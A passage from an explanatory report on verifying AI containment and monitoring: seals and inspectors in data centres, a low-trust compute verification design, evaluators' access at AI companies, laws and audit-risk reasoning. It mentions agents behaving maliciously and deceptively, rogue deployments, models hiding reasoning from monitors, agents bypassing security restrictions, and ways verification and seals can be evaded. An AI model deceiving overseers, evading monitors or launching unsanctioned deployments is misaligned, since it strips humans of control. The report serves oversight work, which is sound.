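The people or models that read the evidence can be a common cause too. METR and Redwood Research had far too much material to read themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied to them but weren't confident that they would have noticed. Having a model from another developer repeat part of the analysis would have reduced this risk, although models from different companies may still share some blind spots.

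A verifier can look for common causes by listing everything that the measure and its signal both depend on, such as administrator accounts, machines, networks, settings files, suppliers and AI models. The verifier can then disable each shared item on a test copy and see whether an alarm still reaches somebody. If the measure stops and no alarm reaches anyone, the signal needs to move off that item.

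One possible outside witness is a company that has no part in running the agent. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 exchanges with the model, and all of them exactly matched their outside record. The operator of that record could not have changed the provider's copies. But when OpenAI or Anthropic runs agents on its own models, the provider is also the operator, so an outside witness would have to hold the copies or their fingerprints.

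## Can seals, cameras and sensors replace inspectors in a data centre?

An operator with physical access to a data centre can undermine attestation and also change the wiring that software evidence depends on. If it runs a second cable around a firewall, the firewall's records may be accurate but cover only part of the traffic. It could also show inspectors one set of servers and run its AI agents on another. A verifier who doesn't trust the operator therefore has to confirm which machines produced the records, how they are cabled, and whether anyone has opened them since the last check.

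Inspectors stationed in the building could verify containment and monitoring, but they are expensive, and the operator may suspect them of spying. Seals, cameras and sensors could take over some of the work, as they have for decades in nuclear inspection.

### How nuclear inspectors avoid measuring everything twice

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. The operator of a store declares what it holds, and inspectors count the containers, weigh and measure some of them, and send samples to a laboratory. They then seal the containers or point a camera at the store. If the seals are intact on the next visit and the pictures show that nobody moved anything, the inspectors can rely largely on the earlier measurements. The IAEA calls this "continuity of knowledge". Like file fingerprinting, it depends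 on an accurate first measurement.

When a seal breaks or a camera stops, inspectors can no longer assume that the contents are the same. They have to investigate and, if nothing else settles the matter, measure again. Neither event proves theft, since a forklift can knock off a seal and a power cut can stop a camera.

Some material, such as spent reactor fuel inside heavy storage casks, is very difficult to measure again. For this material, the IAEA uses two independent devices that work in different ways, such as a seal and a camera, so that one can preserve continuity if the other fails. Suppose a site has 1,000 casks and each device fails on 2% of them in a year. With one device per cask, inspectors would have to re-examine 20 casks a year. Adding a second independent device would reduce that to one cask every two or three years. If half of all failures had a cause common to both devices,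 such as a shared power supply, inspectors would have to re-examine about ten casks a year.

Nuclear inspectors still have to return, and how often depends on how quickly a state could turn the nuclear material into a weapon. The IAEA's usual goal is to detect the diversion of highly enriched uranium within a month and of spent fuel within three months.

The IAEA can inspect a state less often if the state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material, and an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The IAEA must also have found no sign that the state has diverted declared material or is hiding undeclared material or activities. It can then extend the three-month goal for spent fuel to a year, for example, and make some visits at short notice. It reviews its conclusion every year. The reduction therefore depends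 on evidence about the whole country, which the seals and cameras in one store cannot provide.

### From uranium to servers

Inspectors could treat AI chips similarly, by counting them, recording their serial numbers, tracing the cables and sealing the racks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the accounting rules this would need. States would keep every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared facility and update a register of these clusters at least every 90 days. They would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, because a state could otherwise report a working chip as broken and keep using it.

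Seals would be harder to manage in a data centre than in a uranium store, because servers need repairs. If 5% of 10,000 servers needed opening each year, technicians would break about ten seals a week to make repairs. An inspector would have to attend each repair or examine the server afterwards.

A more serious problem is that a seal can show only that a server's physical contents haven't changed, while many proposed AI rules concern what the server does. An intact seal on a container of uranium shows that the uranium is still inside, but a server with an intact seal can run an approved model in the morning and a forbidden one in the afternoon.

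### How reliably seals reveal tampering

Seals have done badly in tests. In 1997, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States reported that it had found quick and cheap ways to defeat all 94 seals it had studied. The team could take its time examining the seals, while a cheat in a guarded building would have to work unnoticed, so the result doesn't measure how often inspectors miss tampering in practice. It is still a strong reason not to leave a seal unguarded for months.

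Inspectors can also open a random sample of servers. Suppose a state has altered 10 of its 10,000 servers. By the sampling formula used earlier for transcripts, inspectors who open 500 servers have about a 40% chance of opening at least one altered server, and those who open 2,000 have about an 89% chance. If they recognise only half of the altered servers they open, the chances of finding one fall to about 22% and 65%.

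Repeated visits make detection much more likely. If the alterations stay in place and the inspectors recognise them, checking a new random sample of 500 servers every month would find at least one altered server within a year more than 99% of the time. The state could try to restore the servers before each visit, but it would have to open them again, getting past the seals in view of the cameras, so seals and inspections are more effective together than separately.

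Sampling works much less well against chips altered before they reached the data centre. Ansari considers it economically implausible for even a state to modify thousands of finished chips one by one, and thinks a hidden change introduced during design or manufacture is the more serious threat. Such a change could affect every chip in a production run, so any sample would contain it, but inspectors might still miss it. Researchers have demonstrated alterations that are nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

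### What the IAEA lost in Iran

The IAEA lost its knowledge of Iran's nuclear programme in stages. In June 2022, Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras along with other monitoring equipment. Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants and measure the uranium there, so they kept track of the stockpile. But some of the cameras had filmed workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Without those recordings, the agency could no longer tell how many centrifuges Iran had built, and it later said it would not be able to restore that knowledge.

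In June 2025, Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites. The IAEA stopped verification when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety, according to Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text of a report by IAEA director general Rafael Grossi. Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. Inspectors had previously been in Iranian facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. In November 2026, they still couldn't verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, or locate another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium.

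New cameras would not solve this, because they can preserve only what inspectors already know. Iran would first have to declare what it has and where, and inspectors would then have to go and measure it. The IAEA's board wants to know where the uranium is, how much there is, its chemical form and enrichment level, and the number of centrifuges.

Even a new measurement might not settle what happened in the meantime. The missing stockpile is enriched to 60%, so about 42 kg of it contains 25 kg of uranium-235, which the IAEA assumes could be enough for a bomb. If inspectors found 90% of the stockpile, the missing 10% would be slightly more than 42 kg. It might be under rubble, or somebody might have moved it. Grossi's report says the agency can't conclude that there has been no diversion, but that isn't evidence that Iran diverted anything.

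The main obstacle to a new measurement is political. In September 2025, the IAEA and Iran agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections, including at the damaged sites, but Iran declared the agreement void that November. A second war began in February 2026. *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (Israel National News) reports a statement by four Western governments that inspectors have since worked only at the Bushehr power plant. *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that Grossi has proposed a gradual return, but Iran now wants a wider political agreement first. *غروسي* (Asharq Al-Awsat) quotes an Iranian deputy foreign minister who suspects that inspections of the bombed sites would help the United States judge how well its weapons worked.

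A state that declares its data centres may have a similar fear, with some reason. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in gathering chips into known facilities because others could disable them more easily if the state broke the agreement. They could use the register that helps inspectors find the chips as a list of targets.

Inspectors who returned to a data centre after a year away could recount the chips fairly quickly, but they could not tell from the count what the chips had computed. In the meantime, the operator could have trained a forbidden model, copied it elsewhere and wiped the machines. The verifier therefore needs records that are made while the chips are running and that the operator cannot rewrite later.

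### A design for rival states

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a way to make such records. Cankaya assumes that the operator wants to cheat, that the verifier wants to steal the operator's secrets, and that each has the backing of a powerful state. The system would work as follows:

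1. The operator divides its AI chips into units, perhaps of a few hundred each, which can communicate with the outside only through certain cables.
2. A network tap on each cable copies the passing data and computes fingerprints of it. Only the fingerprints go to the verifier. The operator computes them too, to make sure that the tap is sending nothing else.
3. The operator stores the data, or keeps the means to reproduce it exactly, and writes a list of what each stretch of data was.
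4. At any later time, the verifier can pick some fingerprints at random. The operator then has to feed the matching data into an isolated room in the same building.
5. Computers in the room compare the data with the fingerprints, run the recorded computation again, and check whether the result is the same and whether the rules allowed that work.

Because the verifier already holds the fingerprints, the operator can't swap in innocent data after learning which records the verifier has picked. If the operator can't produce matching data, it fails the check.

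The isolated room would contain at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Every set would receive the same data, and a result would leave the room only if every set produced it. Neither side would then have to trust the other's chips. This is a large advantage because nuclear researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. Both sides would still have to trust the parts that direct the signals, such as the splitters that send the same light down two fibres. The splitters are little more than joined glass, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

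Repeating a computation exactly is hard because computers round numbers as they add them, and the same additions in a different order can give a slightly different answer. Cankaya would have the operator record the type of chip, the model's exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the number of requests processed together changes constantly while a model is answering users, so the extra record-keeping should be small.

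The 3/n rule for seeded tests applies here too, so 3,000 random checks that find no false records would support a claim that fewer than 0.1% of the records are false, whether there are a million records or a billion. But if only ten records in a million are false, 3,000 checks have about a 3% chance of finding one.

Cankaya argues that the chance of discovery can still deter a state that wants to keep its cheating secret, since a single failure would expose it. Deterrence works when the chance of discovery, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. At a 3% chance, the loss would have to be more than 30 times the gain. That may be realistic for a minor breach of an important treaty, but hardly for a violation that would give a state a decisive military advantage.

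An alarm also has to be convincing. If a computation gives a different result when it is rerun, the operator may have lied, or a chip may have made an error. A verifier that treats every fault as cheating will soon destroy the agreement, but a state has less to fear from discovery if it can blame every discrepancy on faulty equipment. Cankaya wants both sides to learn in advance which false alarms are common and to agree on a procedure for investigating other alarms, though he leaves the details of that procedure open.

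### Why the design still needs guards

The taps record only what passes through the cables, so the system fails if data can enter or leave some other way. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore treats physical security as a prerequisite. Somebody has to constantly monitor the outer perimeter, the people who enter, the devices they touch and the cables to the taps. Sensors monitor for suspicious radio signals and sounds. Inspectors also examine random samples of the equipment, including any seals. Cankaya considers seals a useful extra layer, but doubts that unguarded hardware will be able to reveal all tampering by a highly capable state in the near future, if ever.

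Hidden signals only need to be kept slow. Cankaya thinks holding them below a few kilobits per second is much more achievable than eliminating them. At one kilobit per second, copying out a one-terabyte model would take more than 250 years, although a ten-megabyte document would take less than a day. The isolated room needs much stricter protection, because the verifier's computers handle the operator's secrets there and even a few leaked bits could matter. But the room might hold only three racks, which would make it far easier to guard than a whole data centre.

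Nobody has built the full system. Cankaya wants it to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to deploy. Some of the parts don't exist yet, including a simple, hardwired device for removing hidden signals from network traffic. He also lists installing the taps securely and supplying them with power as unsolved problems. Installation is especially important because a tap on the wrong cable would record the wrong traffic for years, and the records would show no errors.

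Mathematical proofs might eventually replace the isolated room. A zero-knowledge proof shows, without revealing the data, that somebody carried out a computation correctly. In one published test, a single chip took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, the word fragments that models process. At that speed, 3,000 proofs would take one chip about 28 days, or 28 chips one day. That is manageable, but such proofs don't yet reproduce the exact rounding of AI chips, and the largest models would take longer.

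### What inspectors could use now

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of evidence, and the three that depend on people could start soonest. The other three are security features inside chips, taps and power sensors. The security features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but states might have to replace chips that are too insecure. Taps and power sensors could be added to existing chips. With sensors, the verifier compares the total work the operator has declared with the total that the power readings suggest. If the readings suggest much more work than the operator declared, that would point to undeclared work. But nobody can yet estimate precisely enough how much power a given task should use.

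Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-related methods of monitoring, verification and enforcement, and found that the ones a treaty would need most are generally the least mature. Physical inspection was the only verification method he rated as deployable now. The table below combines his ratings with the views of Baker and colleagues.

| Method | Readiness | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Visits by inspectors | Ready now | Takes a lot of labour and leaves gaps between visits |
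| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Ready soon, with little preparation | Depends on how loyal a cheat's accomplices are |
| Power meters | Ready now for rough estimates | Other heavy computing can look like AI training |
| Remote checks of a chip's location | Near term, using software | States might build equipment to fake the location |
| Network taps with full analysis | Needs research | Nobody has shown that the data can rule out hidden work |
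| Attestation from AI chips | Near term for commercial use; needs research for treaties | The state has physical possession of the chips |
| Proof of how an operator trained a model | Needs research | No protocol is yet both efficient and provably secure |
| Counting operations inside the chip | Needs research | New chips take years to design and spread |

Some of the available methods prove less than they may appear to. A location check measures how quickly a chip answers a signal. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second proves that whatever answered is within about 150 km. That could reveal that a chip has left the country, but not that it has moved to another building nearby. Software that classifies computing work has identified AI training with 95% accuracy when operators cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators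 who disguise their work.

Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop built-in controls, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. A treaty signed before then would have to rely mostly on people and on equipment added to existing machines.

### Inspectors or switched-off chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight of the main proposals for AI treaties, and seven included on-site inspectors. Two 2025 proposals, by Baker and colleagues and by Harack and colleagues, each combine inspectors with tamper-proof cameras, checks inside and outside the chips, and challenge inspections, which a state can demand when it suspects a violation. They differ on other measures. Baker and colleagues include rerunning declared computations, while Harack and colleagues include official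 approval before training starts and licences that a chip needs to keep working.

Scher and colleagues think reliable verification probably requires continuous physical access to the chips, so their plan starts with inspectors who have it. It allows for fewer inspections as states develop tamper-resistant controls inside the chips. If verifiers can't establish what some chips are doing, the operator has to switch those chips off, and the verifiers keep checking that they stay off.

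Seals work much better on switched-off chips than on running ones. Like stored uranium, switched-off chips should do nothing, so any change is suspicious. Inspectors can unplug a rack, seal it and put a meter on its power supply. Anyone who wanted to use the chips secretly would then have to get past both the seal and the meter, which work in different ways. But nobody can use the chips for permitted work either. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that states would be more willing to join if the methods let permitted work continue.

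Continuous inspection is hard to justify for every data centre, but the case for it against a hostile state is strong at present. Seals are unreliable when nobody guards them, and power meters can't identify what the computers are running. The most complete remote system is still a draft, and it requires guards. Sensors can reduce the number of inspectors on each shift and help them decide where to look. They could replace inspectors altogether only if they could withstand attacks by a state that can practise on its own copies of the equipment for as long as it likes.

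Undeclared sites would still need a separate search. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres using more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. They cite Epoch AI, a research organisation that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. It had found the buildings for only about 15% of the total, although it had looked only for large sites.

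## What are outside evaluators allowed to check for themselves?

Outside evaluators of AI companies today have much less power than a treaty inspector would. They come by invitation, and the company helps decide what they see. Charnock and colleagues note that most outside evaluations have tested a model through an API, which lets evaluators send requests and read answers but not see the systems around the model. Evaluators can learn what the model is capable of this way, but to judge the sandbox and the monitor, they have mostly relied on what the company told them.

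### METR's 2025 review of Anthropic

In 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions the models take on their own that could contribute to a later catastrophe. It then asked METR to review the argument. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the nonpublic evidence consisted of existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions and interviews with key employees. The documents included a critique by one of Anthropic's own teams and unredacted samples from earlier tests of the models' behaviour. METR had also measured the models' abilities itself, though not for this review.

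Near the start, METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that the argument seemed to depend on. It followed up on some of the answers, for example by asking how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors. The answer to that question describes a test that METR did not run itself. Readers can't assess the answer either, because METR could not publish Anthropic's responses to the checklist.

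A review of this kind can still find faults in the reasoning. An earlier draft of METR's review raised six significant and 17 minor issues. Anthropic dealt with many of them, and the published version had three significant and nine minor ones. One of the remaining issues concerned Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might pursue a bad goal without ever writing about it, so Anthropic might be overconfident about its monitoring. METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low.

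Documents and interviews can reveal only what somebody at the company knows. A METR researcher who tested Anthropic's live monitoring found gaps that were new to Anthropic, so even honest interview answers would not have mentioned them.

METR did make one direct comparison, between the report with and without Anthropic's redactions. It confirmed that the redactions were small, marked where they occurred and justified on balance. Readers of the public version can therefore rely on METR's judgment of what is missing instead of Anthropic's.

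### Four companies, one live test of monitoring

METR's next project led to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which came out in May 2026 and covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. Each also supplied nonpublic information about how it used and monitored AI internally.

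METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It considered means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one highly robust. METR investigated means and motive by testing models from four companies. Opportunity depends on the companies' safeguards, which METR assessed mainly from published documents and information the companies provided. Anthropic was the only company where METR tested monitoring, in an exercise that an Anthropic employee had initiated separately.

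The companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company could have withdrawn silently before it approved the release of its nonpublic information. A report on four companies would therefore look the same whether or not a fifth had left after seeing an unwelcome finding.

The companies could also redact information about themselves, and METR mentioned these redactions only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledges that the need for good working relationships influenced such decisions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

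A month later, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on more restrictive terms. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published (METR, 2026). METR could test the model through an API, including a version without the usual safety restrictions. OpenAI also updated its answers to METR's questionnaire from the earlier project.

### The September pledges and Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture

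After the Hugging Face incident, evaluators had a stronger case for working inside AI companies. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) points out that testing a model's final version shortly before release could not have caught a problem that arose much earlier in development. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised outside evaluators "employee-like access".

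On 18 September, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. The evaluators will attack models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment (whether they pursue the aims their developer intended) and test their safeguards. Anthropic says that embedded evaluators can watch models during training, speak directly to employees, report incidents and verify that a company is keeping its safety commitments. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

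This description could include live tests of a sandbox, but it doesn't guarantee any. Anthropic said in the announcement that many details were still undecided and that no standards existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report. Outsiders therefore can't yet tell whether Accenture may choose its own tests or publish findings that Anthropic dislikes. The arrangement is not exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

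The way evaluators are funded complicates their independence. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although Anthropic thinks funding should eventually come from a common pool or from governments. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter setting minimum conditions for evaluators: AI companies should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings. The condition on other business could be awkward for a firm like Accenture, which helps companies and governments deploy AI.

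Anthropic said in September that it was also in talks with METR, which would use its own funding. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

### OpenAI's November agreements

OpenAI signed its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It said that assessors would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, saved versions of models and monitoring systems. Access differs for each organisation. The table below combines the terms that OpenAI and Apollo published, as thezvi quotes them, with details from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent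 at all* (2026).

| Evaluator | What it can test or inspect | What it depends on OpenAI for | What it may publish | Who sets the scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Saved versions of selected models; training data, code and monitoring systems | Choice of staff to interview; formal confirmation of what they say | Two reports, with OpenAI's redactions and an account of the limits | Apollo and OpenAI agree on claims, models and periods |
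| METR | Models, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Choice of training run; agreed access and resources | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information | METR sets priorities within the agreed run |
| Transluce | Selected models and OpenAI's alignment tests | Test results, safety documents and approved researchers | Findings, except results about models used only internally | OpenAI and Transluce agree on it; OpenAI approves the access in advance |
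| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Access that OpenAI calls "deep" without defining it | Selected lessons as the work proceeds | OpenAI has published few details |

Reinforcement learning is training in which a model practises tasks and receives scores. METR can design its own experiments on the chosen run, which is valuable, but its results will apply only to that run. OpenAI's other training runs could contain misbehaviour that METR never sees.

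Goodfire works more like a contractor. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve the models. This may improve safety more than a critical report would, but it gives the public little independent evidence.

None of the published terms includes a test of a sandbox or a network block. Apollo will examine monitoring systems, and METR has a preliminary agreement to test monitoring again, though the scope isn't settled. Outsiders would still have to take OpenAI's word for a containment claim such as "our agents cannot get online". METR and Redwood Research's summer pilot came closest to testing such a claim from outside. Reuters reports that it found a potential way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions.

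The rules for talking to employees matter because staff often know where a system is weak. Apollo may speak only to people OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest candidates. If another employee approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Suppose ten of a company's 1,000 employees know about a fault in the monitor. If evaluators interview 50 employees at random, they have about a 40% chance of meeting at least one of the ten. If the company chooses the 50, the chance could be zero, even if nobody means to hide the fault, because managers may nominate people who know the official account.

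Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule has a reasonable justification, since employees can be wrong. But if an engineer says that the monitor misses certain agents, Apollo may need to run a seeded test on the live system to prove it, and its agreed access may not allow that.

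In early December, Apollo complained publicly that the access was narrower still. Alex Meinke, its head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety group, thought this could leave Apollo without a definitive result (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI calls Apollo's claim a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026).

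If Meinke is right, Apollo can hardly assess whether models have misbehaved during internal use, which was one of its four questions. OpenAI's announcement also promised that the first stage alone would include access to several models and to monitoring systems. The complaint at least shows the value of what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency", the evaluator's right to tell the public about the conditions and limits of its work. Without that right, readers might have mistaken a report on a small part of one model's training for a report on OpenAI as a whole.

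### How much access is enough?

OpenAI's critics compare these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, Nightingale's founder, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators until OpenAI fired him, called the promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Two other fired OpenAI safety researchers have made similar criticisms. thezvi says the stated reason for the dismissals was improper sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration, and worries that the dismissals will discourage other employees from being open with evaluators.

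Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that in many cases the company can approve individual members of an evaluator's team. Transluce, an evaluator, said its pilot did not offer employee-like access. Apollo, another evaluator, said its terms fell short of its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

OpenAI replies that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet and says it expects to deepen its relationships with outside evaluators. It told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Companies also fear that evaluators will carry trade secrets to rivals.

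Developers also have legal worries. Charnock and colleagues point out that a court may demand an evaluator's records, as when a US judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. This is a practical concern for OpenAI, which California sued in November, according to ITPro. The state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control. As long as embedded assessments are voluntary, a company that invites evaluators in takes on legal and reputational risks that a more secretive competitor avoids.

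"Employee-level access" is also a poor standard, because most employees can't change a firewall or read every transcript. Charnock and colleagues propose a more useful one, which is to give evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. The developer would have to grant any other access the evaluators requested or give them a specific reason for refusing. Mother Jones quotes a similar standard from METR, which would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions.

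Permission to run tests is more useful for verifying containment and monitoring than permission to read staff messages. An evaluator who can start a harmless agent in every environment can find an open connection that nobody has noticed. Reading Slack is most useful for learning about environments missing from the official list, or alarms that staff no longer take seriously. An evaluator with both permissions could use the messages to decide where to test.

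Brundage and colleagues proposed four assurance levels, which help show how far current arrangements reach. METR's 2025 review resembles level 1, because METR largely accepted Anthropic's account of its systems. The summer pilot at OpenAI produced the firsthand evidence that level 2 requires, but it lasted three weeks instead of months. Apollo has four months but is not free to follow a problem wherever it leads.

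Level 3 requires years of access to everything, which no current arrangement offers. Level 4 evidence would have to be reliable even if the company that owns the machines tried to deceive evaluators, and most of the equipment for producing it is still at the research stage.

### Protecting secrets during a live test

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, argue that on-site testing can protect secrets better than remote testing. A remote evaluator may need credentials that work over the internet, and anyone who stole them might reach the model weights or remove safety controls. On site, the evaluator can work on a company computer in a locked room.

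Under their proposals, the company running the bug-fixing agent might let the evaluator start test agents, attempt connections and see whether the monitor raises an alarm, but not read the agent's other work. The company would log everything the evaluator does and could withdraw access immediately. It would also screen notes before they leave the building and keep the evaluator away from unrelated projects. The evaluator may also need an escort, who should not come from the monitoring team, because the test can't accurately measure how quickly that team responds if its members know about a seeded test in advance.

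Other industries use many of these precautions. European Central Bank inspectors get lockable offices and read-only access to a bank's systems. In US patent cases, experts read the opposing side's source code on that side's secured computers and cannot take copies away. Certain senior US bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar waiting period before AI evaluators join a competitor. With strict enough rules, evaluators might be less likely to leak secrets than an AI company's own employees, who may be free to join a rival immediately.

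OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The company had already tried some of these precautions during the summer pilot, when it escorted the two researchers on site and gave them devices that never left the premises. Despite these restrictions, the researchers were able to examine internal code and find serious flaws.

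Publication was more restricted. Reuters reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, the public got only a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Outsiders therefore had to rely on a short account of direct checks and could not examine the checks themselves.

Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators control the text of a detailed public report. The developer could redact sensitive information but not merely embarrassing findings, and the evaluators would say whether any redactions affected their conclusions. Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses, which could let a developer withdraw before publication. These might persuade a nervous company to take part, but they would bring back the problem of silent withdrawals from METR's 2026 report.

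Live assessments also take engineers' and lawyers' time, and few organisations are qualified to carry them out. Standard contracts and a single contact person at the company would reduce the work. Some of the evidence could also go into reports the law already requires.

### What the law requires

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires outside testing of models. Appendix 3.5 of its safety and security chapter, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". An evaluator could do that through an API without testing the firewall around an internal agent.

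Illinois has gone further towards requiring audits of the company itself. Its SB 315 requires large developers of advanced AI to publish a framework that includes a description of how they use third parties to assess the effectiveness of their safeguards. Section 10(d) also requires them to hire a third party every year for "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". That wording does not oblige the auditor to test any particular measure. An auditor could reasonably choose to run some tests, but one who only read documents and interviewed staff might also satisfy the requirement.

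California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal AI use. Officials get regular information about the risk, but it comes from the developers' own assessments.

OpenAI and five other companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. According to ITPro, OpenAI describes its commitment under the accord as "independent assessments of our safety controls", which could mean live tests or reviews of paperwork. OpenAI says its November agreements support this commitment, but the published terms of those agreements include no test of containment.

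## When is less direct checking justified?

None of these laws specifies how often anyone must test a sandbox or a monitor. Financial auditors have detailed rules on a similar question. Every year, they decide how much they can rely on a company's own controls, such as software that blocks a payment without a matching invoice, and how many of the figures they must check themselves.

### When auditors can rely on controls

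PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines the risks that auditors weigh. PCAOB is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets the rules for auditing companies listed in the United States. Some auditors multiply these risks together in what they call the audit risk model:

AR = IR × CR × DR

- AR, audit risk, is the chance that the accounts contain a serious error and the auditor approves them anyway.
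- IR, inherent risk, is the chance that a serious error arises in the first place, leaving the company's controls aside.
- CR, control risk, is the chance that the controls neither prevent the error nor catch it in time.
- DR, detection risk, is the chance that the auditor's own tests miss it.

The auditor chooses an acceptable audit risk, estimates the inherent and control risks, and works out how much detection risk that leaves. Suppose the acceptable audit risk is 5% and the auditor assumes an error is certain to arise, so inherent risk is 100%. If the controls are worthless, control risk is also 100%, and the auditor's tests can have at most a 5% chance of missing the error. If the controls would stop 60% of errors, control risk falls to 40% and the permitted detection risk rises to 12.5%.

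For an AI developer, IR might be the chance that somebody sets up a sandbox with an open connection. CR would be the chance that the developer's change reviews and tamper signals miss it, and DR would be the chance that a verifier's connection tests miss it.

Allowing two and a half times as much detection risk reduces the work by a smaller factor. Suppose a verifier picks environments at random from a very large number to check whether 5% or more are open. Each test that finds nothing multiplies the chance of having missed the problem by 0.95. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 59 tests, and reducing it to 12.5% takes 41. Reviews and signals that catch 60% of errors would let the verifier accept the 12.5% chance, saving less than a third of the tests. If they caught 90%, the verifier would need only 14 tests.

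The verifier also has to justify the estimate of control risk. Under PCAOB's *AS 2301*, auditors who want to rely on a control need evidence that it worked throughout the period. The types of evidence, from weakest to strongest, are: asking staff, watching them work, reading the documents, and independently carrying out the control again. Asking staff is never enough on its own. By that standard, a verifier who had only a developer's answers about its change reviews could not use them to justify testing the sandbox less.

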